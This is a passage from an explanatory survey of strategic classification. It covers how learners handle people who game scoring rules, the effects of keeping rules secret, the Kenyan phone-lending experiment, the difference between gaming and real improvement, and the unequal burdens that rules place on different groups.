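The remedy is to accept a point whenever at least a fraction $1/(k+2)$ of the remaining rules accept it. If the learner accepts an unqualified person, it discards every rule that accepts the point he presented, which is at least that fraction of them. If it rejects a qualified person, she can't have moved, because people move only to gain acceptance, so the learner knows her true features. She had at most $k+1$ points to choose from, and fewer than $1/(k+2)$ of the rules accept each one, so more than $1/(k+2)$ of the rules reject them all. The learner discards those rules. Since every mistake removes at least this fraction, the learner makes at most $(k+2)\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ mistakes,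 or 27 in the star with ten rules. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than $k-1$ mistakes on such a star, or nine here.

This is a heavy penalty when people have many options. On a star with 1,000 outer points and 1,000 rules, an opponent can force any deterministic algorithm to make 999 mistakes, whereas halving would make at most nine if nobody responded. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) points out that a learner can get a bound proportional to the number of rules just by trying them one at a time and dropping each when it errs. On such a graph, no deterministic algorithm does much better than this.

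In ordinary online learning, the Littlestone dimension of a class is the exact number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic algorithm. It is the depth of the deepest tree of cases in which the opponent can contradict every prediction while some rule in the class still fits all the answers. Each case has two branches because the learner can wrongly accept or wrongly reject it.

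Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, built a similar tree for people who respond. Each case has one branch for wrongly rejecting a person at $x$, and a separate branch for each point he could present and be wrongly accepted at. A wrongful rejection reveals the person's true features, so a rule fits it only if it would have accepted him. After a wrongful acceptance at $v$, the learner doesn't know where the person started, so a rule fits if it would have rejected at least one of the people who could have presented $v$. The depth of the deepest such tree is again the exact number of mistakes an opponent can force.

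Classes that are learnable without gaming stay learnable when each person has a limited number of options. If that number is at most $k$ and the class has Littlestone dimension $d$, some algorithm makes at most on the order of $k \times d$ mistakes. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) credit this bound to two earlier papers. The bound is infinite when $k$ is infinite, but the problem may still be easy. For example, if everyone can present anything, every rule accepts everyone or rejects everyone, and the learner knows which is right after one mistake.

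### When the learner does not know people's options

Several of these methods work only if the learner knows what people can do. The vote with the lowered threshold, for example, uses the manipulation graph. A learner who is unsure can list the possibilities and choose the rule with the best worst case, as Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld proposed for unknown costs. They also gave an efficient algorithm for finding that rule. Podimata reports that the algorithm's distance from the rule shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ steps. The method assumes that the unknown cost is the same for everyone.

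For people who arrive in sequence, Ahmadi and colleagues start from a list of candidate graphs. They run copies of their algorithm under each graph and combine the votes as if people could use any arrow in any of the graphs. The number of graphs enters the mistake bound only through its logarithm, so going from ten candidates to 100 raises that term from 2.3 to 4.6. But the maximum degree of the combined graph multiplies the whole bound, so the bound grows little when the list contains many similar graphs and can grow much more when the graphs give people very different options.

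### Rules with a random element

All the mistake bounds so far are for deterministic learners. Randomness can help even a learner that publishes only one rule. Podimata credits Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg with showing, in 2020, that the most accurate rule may have to be random. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified and hold a real certificate, faking one costs 1, and acceptance is again worth 2 more than rejection. If the learner accepts everyone who shows a certificate, all the unqualified applicants will fake one, and the learner will be right half the time. If it instead accepts a random half of those who show one, a fake brings an expected gain of 1 for a cost of 1, so nobody bothers. The learner is then right about all the unqualified and half the qualified, or 75% of the time. But the lottery turns away half the qualified people, and Podimata warns that random rules can be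 legally problematic.

Such a lottery helps much less when an adversary chooses who arrives next. Ahmadi and colleagues return to the star, with a learner that publishes a chance of acceptance for each point and draws the result after people respond. If the centre's chance is at least one half, the adversary sends an unqualified person from an outer point, who can move to the centre. If an outer point's chance is at least one half, it sends an unqualified person from that point. Otherwise, it sends a qualified person from the centre. The learner is wrong in at least half the rounds on average, while the best of ten fixed rules is wrong in at most a tenth.

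The result changes if the learner draws a rule at random and shows it to people before they respond. The adversary still has to choose the next person without knowing the draw, but that person responds to the drawn rule, which the learner knows. In a few randomly chosen rounds, the learner can also announce that it will accept the next person unconditionally. People in those rounds have no reason to alter their features, so the learner sees their true features and can work out how every rule in the class would have done. With ten rules and a million people, this algorithm would accept about 13,000 people unconditionally. Its Stackelberg regret grows like $T^{2/3}$ if the adversary fixes the sequence of people in advance.

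*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) improved this regret bound to $\sqrt{T \log|\mathcal{H}|}$, the best possible rate even when nobody games the rule. For randomised learners, strategic behaviour therefore increases long-run regret by at most a constant factor.

### Keeping the rule secret

The argument for secrecy is that people can't tailor their features to a rule they don't know. Credit-scoring companies keep their formulas secret, partly to protect them from competitors. If applicants really learned nothing about the formula, they would have no reason to change one feature rather than another, and the learner could use the rule that works best on unaltered data.

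In practice, people learn something about a secret rule. Guides to raising one's credit score are easy to find, and a German campaign collected credit data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) therefore assumes that people estimate the rule $f$ from other people's results and respond to their estimate, $\hat f$. The learner designed $f$ for people who know it. The price of opacity is the learner's error rate when people respond to $\hat f$ minus its error rate when they respond to $f$. Secrecy hurts the learner if this price is positive.

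A small misunderstanding about the cut-off can lead the school to reject many qualified children. Suppose the school keeps its cut-off of 140 secret and parents believe it is 138. Those who can afford it buy books until they have 138, those who already have 138 or 139 buy none, and the school turns away every qualified child with 101 to 139 books. Guessing too high does less harm. If parents believe the cut-off is 142, the only qualified families who give up are those with 101 or 102 books. Others buy more than they need, but their children get in.

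Secrecy changes the result only for people whom the rule would accept if published but rejects when secret. It therefore hurts the learner exactly when the qualified people in this group outnumber the unqualified. The published rule would have wrongly accepted the unqualified ones, so their share of the population can't exceed that rule's error rate. If the whole group's share is more than twice that error rate, the price of opacity must be positive. When a learner has prepared well for gaming, secrecy has few errors to correct and many qualified people it can cause the learner to reject.

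Secrecy can help a learner that has not prepared for strategic behaviour. If the school used a cut-off of 100 but kept it secret, and parents guessed 98, nearly all the unqualified children would fall just short, while the qualified ones would get in without their parents buying any books. But this only works while parents guess too low. If they found out the true cut-off, the school would again admit everyone with more than 60 books.

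Ghalme and colleagues measured how much accuracy a learner loses by keeping its classifier secret, using 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, Hardt and colleagues' algorithm and simulated responses. When applicants had seen only a few other people's results, secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points. After 4,096 examples the loss was still about 4 points, because many applicants moved in the right direction but stopped short of the boundary. The experiment also used Prosper's social network to simulate what each person could learn from contacts. One applicant would have got a loan with her true features, but most of her contacts had been refused, so she drew the wrong conclusion, changed her application and was refused too. People with few contacts were the most likely to make such errors.

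The harm arises because the learner doesn't know what people believe. If it knew how they form their estimate, it could prepare for that instead, and the usual guarantees would apply.

Secrecy also causes trouble when the rule changes over time. Shao and colleagues assume that people know only past rules, as applicants do when universities publish earlier cut-offs, and respond to a weighted average of them. A rule's weight is multiplied by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, for each round further back it lies. If the school moved its cut-off from 100 to 140 without announcing it, families with 101 to 139 books would think they were safe and do nothing, and the school would reject their children. In the worst case, such mistakes continue for about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds after the learner has found the right rule, or about ten rounds if $\gamma$ is 0.9.

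Secrecy also deprives the learner of information. When people know the rule, a rejection shows that the person has not altered their features. When they are guessing, they may alter their features and be rejected anyway, so a rejection no longer reveals where they started. This can multiply the number of mistakes by the largest number of starting points from which people can reach the same features. Both penalties are worst cases for deterministic learners, so they do not show how much harm secrecy usually does.

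The learner can also reveal part of the truth by publishing a list of possible rules that must include the real one, as in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024). One of the paper's examples is a firm that tells job candidates which topics may come up in an interview. Suppose the interview will cover one of four equally likely topics, passing is worth 1, and preparing a topic costs a good candidate 0.3 and a weak one 0.6. If the firm names the topic, everyone prepares it and passes. If it says nothing, preparing a topic has an expected value of only 0.25, which is less than it costs any candidate, so nobody prepares and everyone fails. If it narrows the list to two, preparing each topic has an expected value of 0.5, so good candidates prepare both and pass, while weak ones prepare neither and fail.

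To choose the best list, the firm has to know what candidates already believe. Cohen and colleagues found efficient ways to compute this list when each candidate's qualification is a single number and candidates consider all possible rules equally likely. For arbitrary beliefs, the problem is NP-hard.

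## How people respond in practice

Nearly all the methods so far assume that people know the rule, or estimate it sensibly, and then choose the response that benefits them most. There is plenty of evidence that people respond to real scoring rules, but it is harder to establish whether they respond as well as they could.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, list documented cases of strategic behaviour, including ones involving New York's high-school exit exams, report cards for health providers and pollution monitoring in China. After a census in Indonesia added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, to appear less wealthy. In Chile, stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish can teach vendors how inspectors work and so help them evade the ban. Podimata also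 cites the studies from Chile, New York and China.

Cases like these show that people changed what they did or reported once something depended on it. Judging whether a response was the best one available also requires knowing what the person understood about the rule and what they would have given up by acting differently. These cases rarely show either, but an experimenter can control both.

### Paying people to fool an app

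In Kenya, phone apps lend money based on how applicants use their phones. At the time of the experiment, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. One fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and then taken $30,000 in one day.

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of an experiment that imitated these apps. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, whose phones ran an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, including calls, texts and battery use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as their income. The true values came mostly from a survey at enrolment.

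Participants received 100 shillings (about $1) for each week in which they uploaded their data, plus any rewards they earned. In the first phase, the app offered randomly chosen people a reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. In other weeks, no reward depended on what people did, so the researchers could record their natural behaviour.

When an app paid people to change particular behaviours, they did, though some behaviours changed far more than others. The number of texts sent was 49 times as responsive to a given reward as the number of people called during working hours. A reward for missed incoming calls also increased the number of texts sent, perhaps because people were asking their friends to ring.

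The researchers used these responses to estimate costs. In their model, person $i$ has a natural level $x^0_{ik}$ of behaviour $k$, and moving to another level $x$ costs

$$\frac{c_k}{2\gamma_i}\,(x - x^0_{ik})^2,$$

where $c_k$ measures how hard the behaviour is to change and $\gamma_i$ how good the person is at gaming. If the rule pays $\beta_k$ for each unit, the best response is to move to $x^0_{ik} + \gamma_i\beta_k/c_k$. The estimate of $c_k$ was 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, with money in US cents. A reward of one cent per unit would therefore lead someone with $\gamma_i = 1$ to send about 29 extra texts or make about two extra calls. The person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as the person at the 10th.

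This variation between people is what makes gaming harmful here. If everyone had the same $\gamma$, a rule that pays in proportion to behaviour would raise everyone's payment by the same amount, and the learner could subtract it. An ordinary rule is fitted to natural behaviour. The adjusted rule is fitted to the behaviour that the rule itself will produce, by choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimise

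$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(y_i - \alpha - \sum_k \beta_k\big(x^0_{ik} + \gamma_i\beta_k/c_k\big)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $y_i$ is the payment that matches the person's true characteristic. Gaming of feature $k$ adds $\gamma_i\beta_k^2/c_k$ to the payment, so halving a weight cuts the distortion to a quarter. The ordinary rule for income took off 0.395 cents for each text sent, because people with high incomes sent fewer. The adjusted rule took off only 0.107 cents, which makes the distortion from that feature about 14 times smaller. It also dropped incoming texts, which are easy to change, and hardly altered the weight on calls.

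### How the adjusted rule did

In the second phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that the user was, say, a high earner. The researchers randomised which rule the app used to guess and whether people could see it. People who could see the rule got its formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders. The table gives the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what people were paid and what they should have been paid given their true characteristics, pooled over all the characteristics.

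| | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule hidden** | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| **Rule shown, as the model predicted** | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| **Rule shown, actual result** | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people could see the rule, the adjusted version's error was 11% lower, a difference unlikely to arise by chance ($p = 0.021$). For income alone, the errors were $3.68 and $3.48, but this comparison is based on 90 and 74 weekly observations, and the difference could easily have arisen by chance ($p = 0.495$).

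The middle row bears on the best-response assumption. The model predicted that showing people the ordinary rule would roughly double the rule's error, but the actual increase was about a fifth of the predicted increase. The model's forecast for the adjusted rule was close. So a model of best responses, with costs estimated from the behaviour of much the same people, correctly predicted which rule would do better but greatly overstated the harm from gaming the ordinary rule.

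People who could not see the rule often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. When asked to use their phones like a high earner, they tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, while the rule rewarded the opposite, though these estimates are imprecise. Across all the characteristics, only 38.5% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when the rule was hidden, compared with 75.4% when it was shown.

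Secrecy therefore worked well in Nairobi, where even the ordinary rule did better hidden than the adjusted rule did in the open. Secrecy did harm in Ghalme and colleagues' loan simulations, where qualified applicants could misjudge a cut-off, but the Kenyan rule paid on a sliding scale, so honest people had no cut-off to misjudge. The experiment also could not test how long a secret lasts, because the researchers never gave anyone a hidden rule for a characteristic after showing them a rule for it. A borrower with months to spare and 30 SIM cards may have a better chance of working out a hidden rule than the participants did.

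The size of the adjusted rule's advantage is less certain than its direction. In the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that they chose characteristics partly because the two rules differed on them, which favours characteristics whose rules are sensitive to gaming. They also lost one week of data to a server failure. Early versions of the adjusted rule mishandled gaming ability, though they calculate that the median rule they used still achieved 90% of the improvement expected from the final version. The estimates also depend on the analysis. Showing people the ordinary rule raised its error by 23% in the 2020 and 2025 papers, but by 17% in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), an intermediate version based on the same experiment.

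The setting limits how far the result applies to lending. Phone use predicted income and intelligence only weakly, accounting for about 3% of the variation between people, so both rules made large errors even when nobody was gaming them. The participants had discussed ways of changing their phone use when they joined, which most loan applicants have not. On the other hand, they had only a week to respond and could gain at most about $10.

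Few learners could run such an experiment before publishing a rule, so the researchers also tested whether people could guess the costs. They asked 171 people, including some experts, to predict how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). They implied that the number of calls was about 1.4 times as hard to change as the number of texts, but the measured ratio was about 14. Even so, in a simulation for income, a rule built on the guesses achieved about four fifths of the improvement possible with the measured costs. For intelligence, it made almost no difference. Rough knowledge of costs can therefore be useful, although Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld showed that in the worst case a small error ruins the rule.

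### Misjudging what matters

The Kenyan participants had a calculator that showed what each change was worth. Most people who receive an explanation of a decision get something vaguer, such as a list of the features that counted most. In the user study in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi et al., 2024), most participants responded sub-optimally even though they had an explanation of how much each feature contributed.

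Suppose an admissions score is 0.7 times an exam mark plus 0.3 times an essay mark. An applicant needs six more points and has time to raise her marks by ten in total. If she spends all that time on the exam, she gains seven points and gets in. If she thinks the two marks count equally and splits her time, she gains five and is rejected. Ebrahimi and colleagues use a theoretical model to work out when such misperceptions lead people to put too much effort into one feature and too little into another. Some people then miss the cutoff, while others exceed it by more than they need to.

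As with a secret rule, the learner gains when such mistakes stop unqualified people and loses when they stop qualified ones.

The participants had received an explanation, so the study isolates how people use what they are told. It doesn't test how they would act if a real loan or university place were at stake and they could get advice and try again. The mistakes might then shrink, probably by more for people who can afford advice.

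### Listeners who manage their recommendations

Users of a recommender system rarely know its formula, but they can see that what they click on affects what they get next. Most of these systems treat a "like" as evidence about the song or video alone. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) tested whether users also take later recommendations into account. Its experiment used a purpose-built music player and varied what participants learned about the recommendation algorithm and how much their actions mattered for what came afterwards.

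The paper concludes that strategic behaviour of this kind is common and that platforms cannot ignore it. In a survey after the experiment, nearly half the participants said they behaved this way on real platforms. Some said they ignored things they liked so that the system would not recommend too many similar things.

These users and the platform both want good recommendations, yet the users feed it false data. Someone who enjoys one children's song but does not want fifty more has good reason to skip it, and a system that takes the skip at face value will infer that she dislikes the song. Her choice depends on how she thinks the algorithm works, and she may be wrong. The experiment varied the information people received, so it could test whether beliefs about an algorithm change behaviour. The figure of nearly a half is weaker evidence, because participants were reporting their own behaviour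 just after a study that might have drawn their attention to the subject.

### Building mistakes into the model

A learner that counts on perfect responses can choose a bad rule if people respond imperfectly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that the standard model leads to overly conservative cut-offs, and that the remedy is to change the assumptions about behaviour. Podimata reports that they also showed that the standard algorithms are brittle when people depart from the assumed best response.

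The brittleness comes from families clustering exactly at the cut-off. When the school that selects pupils by the number of books at home sets a cut-off of 140, the standard model predicts that many families will have exactly 140 books and none will have between 101 and 139. A small misunderstanding is then enough to make the whole cluster miss the cut-off.

In the noisy-response model that Jagadeesan and colleagues propose, each person best-responds to a version of the rule that contains a random error. Suppose that every number of books is equally common among homes, and that a third of parents think the cut-off is ten books lower than it is, a third know it exactly and a third think it is ten higher. If the school sets the cut-off at 140, the parents who guess too low stop at 130, and the school rejects their children if they started with fewer than 140 books. Among those who guess too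 high, families with 101 to 110 books give up. If the school sets the cut-off at 130 instead, it admits some unqualified children but rejects far fewer qualified ones, and makes about a fifth fewer errors overall. The best cut-off is therefore lower than 140, which would be best if everyone responded perfectly. If the errors are spread smoothly instead of falling into three groups, the share of families who get in also changes gradually as the cut-off moves, so a slightly wrong forecast of behaviour does only slight damage.

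A learner can also work without a model of people's mistakes. Podimata points out that the guarantee for Grinder, an algorithm by Chen and colleagues, holds however people respond, provided that nobody moves further than a known distance. This protects the learner against any error within that distance, but doesn't let it take advantage of some errors being more common than others.

A learner using the noisy-response model has to decide how much noise to assume, and this choice seems to matter a great deal in the Kenyan data. Björkegren and colleagues compared how well different versions of their model predicted which published rules would do best. Their noise consisted of unexplained differences in people's ability to game a rule, whereas Jagadeesan and colleagues put it in people's perception of the rule. With no noise, the model predicted no better than assuming that nobody would game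 the rules. A moderate amount of noise made it more accurate, but too much made it less accurate than ignoring gaming.

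## Telling gaming from real improvement, and who bears the cost

In the book example, parents buy books that nobody reads, so no child becomes a better pupil. But people can often meet a standard by changing something that matters. A student who needs a higher exam mark can study, and a borrower who wants a loan can pay off debts. A learner that treats every response as gaming will also discourage these changes, which it should reward.

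### What makes a change an improvement

An improvement, unlike gaming, raises the quality the learner wants to predict. Suppose a bank finds that people with several credit cards repay more often. An applicant who opens three more cards raises his score but is no more likely to repay, because the cards did not cause the good repayment records. Podimata calls such features proxies, and features that affect the quality causal.

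Gaming can be hard to tell from real improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) considers a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Rewarding contributions will produce better programmers if contributing teaches people to program, but only more contributions if skilled programmers simply contribute more. The company's records could look the same in both cases. Intuition is not a safe guide either. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't raise productivity, although it sounds as if it would.

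They measure what a rule $f$ encourages by the change in average quality $Y$:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after people respond to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

If $I(f)$ is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise they say that it encourages gaming.

A rule can encourage improvement even if it uses only proxies. An exam mark does not cause knowledge, but exams still make people study, because studying is often the easiest way to get a better mark. In a numerical example by Miller and colleagues, one feature raises the quality, which in turn raises a second feature, and the rule rewards only the second. People still work on the first feature if changing both is easier than changing the second alone. So to judge a rule, the learner has to know how hard people's options are as well as what causes what.

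### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues argue that reliably designing rules that encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. They reason that changing a feature raises the quality only if the feature is one of its causes, directly or through other features, so a rule encourages improvement only if it leads people to change a cause.

Suppose a procedure could take any data, and any assumptions about how hard each feature is to change, and either return a rule that encourages improvement or correctly report that none exists. It could then be used to discover causes. For example, suppose we know that either contributions directly cause skill or skill directly causes contributions, but not which. We run the procedure on the assumption that people can change their contributions effortlessly and cannot change anything else, and request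 a rule that raises skill. If contributions cause skill, such a rule exists and the procedure will return one. If skill causes contributions, changing contributions cannot affect skill, so the procedure will report that there is no such rule. The result reveals the direction of the link, and one such request for each link is enough to work out a whole network of causes.

The remaining premise is that observational data generally cannot determine these directions without an experiment or outside knowledge. A procedure that always worked would therefore need one of the two.

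The proof also assumes that if one thing causes another, some change in the first raises the second on average. This is true of many standard models, but not all. If a drug helps half of all patients and harms the other half equally, and nobody can tell in advance who will benefit, its average effect is zero.

A more important limit is that the theorem concerns a procedure that works every time. A company could find one good rule by luck, but to know that it had worked, the company would have to determine whether the rule raised skill, which is a causal question too. Miller and colleagues also point out that they have not shown the task to be computationally hard. A company that can run experiments may find the answer easily.

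### What simple rules can encourage

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) assume that the learner already knows what each kind of effort does, and ask which kinds the learner can encourage. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and homework. A student has a limited amount of effort and can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework from the internet, but the teacher sees only the marks.

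Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 marks to a student's test, an hour of copying adds 3 to her homework, and an hour of study adds 2 to each. She would cheat if only the test counted and copy if only the homework counted. If each counts for half, she studies, because an hour of study raises both marks and adds 2 to her overall grade, while an hour of cheating or copying raises only one mark and adds 1.5. The same is true for any weight on the test between one third and two thirds.

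This stops working if dishonesty pays too well. If cheating and copying each added 5 marks an hour, the student could replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of each, get the same marks and have 12 minutes left over to earn more. She would then never study under any scheme that gives better grades for better marks. In general, let $s_T$ and $s_W$ be the marks that an hour of study adds to the test and the homework, and let $c_T$ and $c_W$ be what an hour of cheating and of copying add. The teacher can get the student to spend all her effort on studying exactly when

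$$\frac{s_T}{c_T} + \frac{s_W}{c_W} \geq 1.$$

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some rule that rewards higher feature values can bring about a given mix of efforts, then so can a linear rule, which adds up the features with fixed weights. An efficient algorithm finds the weights or shows that none exist. If the teacher instead wants the best mix that any rule can bring about, finding it is NP-hard in general, though not when only a few activities are acceptable.

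The teacher in this model knows exactly how much each activity adds to each mark. Miller and colleagues point out that this is causal knowledge, so their argument applies to this result too. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the question to features that affect one another and to people who know only part of the rule or of the causal links.

### Learning when effort changes the outcome

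To predict accurately, a learner also has to treat real improvement differently from gaming. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes two shifts the learner must handle at once: people change their features in response to the rule, and some of those changes then alter the outcomes.

In Hardt and colleagues' model, the learner makes an error when its decision on the new features, $f(\Delta(x))$, differs from the true label of the original ones, $h(x)$. If every change is real, the decision should instead be compared with $h(\Delta(x))$, because the new features accurately describe the person.

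Suppose books do help, so that a child becomes qualified once the home has more than 100. Then any cut-off from 101 to 140 makes no errors, because every family that reaches it has a qualified child by then, and every family too far below to reach it has an unqualified one. If all the changes were gaming, only the cut-off of 140 would be free of errors.

Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, show why strictness helps in this setting. If the learner wrongly accepts some set of features, people may move there and stop, still unqualified. But wrongly rejecting a qualified person does not reduce accuracy as long as she can reach other features that the learner rightly accepts.

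An extreme version of this is a rule that accepts only people whose features exactly match those of a qualified person in the training data. In ordinary learning, the rule would be useless because it would reject nearly everyone new, but here it works if almost every qualified person can reach one of those examples. Suppose 50 small regions cover all the qualified people, each region contains at least 2% of them, and anyone can move to any other point in their own region. About 345 qualified examples are then enough for a 95% chance of making no errors, however complicated the true rule is. The memorised rule does better when people can move further, whereas gaming generally becomes more harmful.

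If the learner must choose from a fixed class of rules, success depends on whether the class contains one that is strict enough. Sharma and Sun proved that a class is learnable for every pattern of possible improvements exactly when it meets two conditions. It must have finite VC dimension, and whenever the data include at least one unqualified person, it must contain a rule that fits the data and accepts only people whom every other fitting rule also accepts.

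The guarantees depend on every change being real. If people could fake the features of a memorised example, the rule would accept every unqualified person within reach of one.

In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) let effort change a person's chance of being qualified without guaranteeing success. A person with features $x$ is qualified with probability $\eta(x)$, and moving to $x'$ changes that probability to $\eta(x')$. When there is one feature and the probability rises with it, the best cut-off lies between the one chosen by ignoring people's responses and the one chosen by treating them all as gaming.

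In the book example, these two cut-offs are 100 and 140. Now suppose that a child's chance of being qualified rises smoothly with the number of books, from 12% at 80 books to 50% at 100 and 88% at 120, and that all numbers of books are equally common. The best cut-off is then about 129. A family with 90 books buys 39 more, which raises the child's chance of being qualified from 27% to 95%. A higher cut-off would make those who reach it more likely to be qualified, but fewer families would try.

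Shrivastava and colleagues also advise learners that cannot estimate $\eta$ well. Under their assumptions, the rule that would be best if all changes were gaming does at least as well as the best rule that ignores responses, even though some changes are real.

In experiments, their method had the lowest error on four of five data sets. On US income data it was wrong in 6.4% of cases, compared with 19.5% for a method that assumes gaming and 40.6% for one that ignores responses. On law-school data, however, the method that assumes gaming was wrong in 30% of cases and the one that ignores responses in 5%. The ranking they proved for the best possible rules therefore does not always hold for rules trained on data.

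The improvements in these experiments were simulated. The researchers estimated $\eta$ from existing data and used the estimate to generate new outcomes, which assumes that a person who acquires certain features will do as well as people who already had them. A bank that assumed this about credit cards would count opening a new card as an improvement. The method avoids sorting features into causes and proxies by treating the observed relationship as causal, which Miller and colleagues say data alone cannot justify.

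### What qualified people pay

Sharma and Sun do not count it as an error when a qualified person has to make an effort to be accepted. If books really help, cut-offs of 101 and 140 are equally good for a school that cares only about accuracy, but a family with 101 books is 1.95 worse off under the higher one.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this cost. The social burden of a rule is the average amount that qualified people would have to spend to be accepted:

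$$B(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' : f(x') = 1} c(x, x') \;\Big|\; y = 1\Big].$$

The average burden includes people who would give up because the price is too high. Suppose that extra books are again useless and that qualified families have between 101 and 140 of them, spread evenly across that range. A cut-off of 100 imposes no burden, while a cut-off of 140 imposes an average burden of 0.98, almost half of what acceptance is worth.

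Milli and colleagues proved that this conflict holds across a broad class of cost functions. They assume that looking less likely to be qualified is free, and that looking more likely to be qualified costs more the further people go. As with separable costs, every rule then amounts to a cut-off, here on the probability of being qualified. The most accurate cut-off is 0.5 without gaming but may be higher with it, and any rule that is then more accurate than the 0.5 cut-off also imposes a greater burden. The most accurate rule, which is the goal of most work on strategic classification, therefore imposes the highest burden of all the cut-offs worth considering.

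For many cases, Milli and colleagues recommend a middle course between strict safeguards against gaming and none at all. After a disaster, an aid organisation that guards too strictly against false claims will put heavy demands on people who need help, but one that does nothing will waste scarce supplies. A learner can also start with a low cut-off and raise it as people find out how to game the rule. Milli and colleagues give the example of romance novelists who swapped tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's recommendations.

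The result covers gaming only. Milli and colleagues say the burden on qualified people may be acceptable if the effort makes unqualified people better. Their assumption about costs is also demanding. Miller and colleagues proved that constructing a cost function that satisfies it from data also requires causal knowledge.

### Who pays more

The burden can fall unevenly even if two groups face the same cost per step. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who treats grammatical errors in an application as a sign of carelessness. Non-native speakers may make such errors even when they are careful, so a careful non-native speaker looks less qualified than an equally careful native speaker and has further to go to reach the cut-off.

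Milli and colleagues checked for this pattern in 301,536 US credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Lenders typically require a score of 58 for their best rates. Among people who repaid their debts, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. The researchers then assumed that each extra point costs a fixed amount and calculated the burden for each group. The gap in burden grew as the cut-off rose, and grew faster if a point cost black borrowers more. The difference in scores comes from real data, but the costs are invented and nobody observed how borrowers responded. A theorem in the same paper already implies that, given the difference in scores, the gap must widen for costs of this kind, so the calculation illustrates the theorem rather than testing it.

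Unequal costs also lead to wrong decisions. Suppose that extra books cost some families 0.05 each and a poorer group 0.10, perhaps because they live far from a cheap bookshop. A poorer family with 101 books would have to pay 3.90 for the 39 more it needs to reach the cut-off of 140, and acceptance is worth less than that. Buying books is worthwhile for poorer families only if they need fewer than 20, so the school rejects their qualified children from homes with 101 to 120 books.

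The school could reply that a lower cut-off lets in unqualified children. At 120, it would judge all the poorer children correctly, but unqualified children from richer homes with 81 to 100 books could get in if their families bought more. At 130, it would turn away qualified children from poorer homes with 101 to 110 books and admit unqualified children from richer homes with 91 to 100.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that this is a general pattern when a learner must use the same rule for everyone. The only errors made by any rule worth considering are accepting unqualified members of the group with lower costs and rejecting qualified members of the group with higher costs. Using a different cut-off for each group would avoid both errors, but the paper notes that learners can rarely do this, particularly if the law protects the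 groups.

The school's reply is true, but it does not show that 140 is the right cut-off. If both groups are the same size and all numbers of books are equally common, every cut-off from 120 to 140 produces the same number of errors. The school therefore has to choose between them by deciding whether wrongly rejecting a poorer child is worse than wrongly admitting a richer one.

### Subsidies that help only the learner

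Hu and colleagues found that subsidising the poorer group's costs can leave some people in both groups worse off and nobody better off, because the learner that pays the subsidy may respond by raising the cut-off.

In the book example, suppose the school dislikes rejecting qualified children and has set the cut-off at 120. If it then pays half the price of books for poorer families, everyone pays 0.05 per book, and the school can raise the cut-off to 140 and judge every child correctly. A poorer family with 110 books used to buy ten at 0.10 each, for a total of 1.00. Now it buys 30 at 0.05 and pays 1.50. All other poorer families with 101 to 139 books also pay more than before. Richer families with qualified children pay more too, and richer families with unqualified children lose their places. Only the school gains, provided that it values the extra accuracy more than the money it spends.

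In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the learner pays 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the cut-off from about 0.40 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Acceptance is worth 1, and a member of that group who starts at 0.35 pays 0.47 to get in without the subsidy and 0.99 with it. Qualified people who start just below 0.35 no longer get in. In some other cases, everyone, including the learner, would prefer that nobody could change their features.

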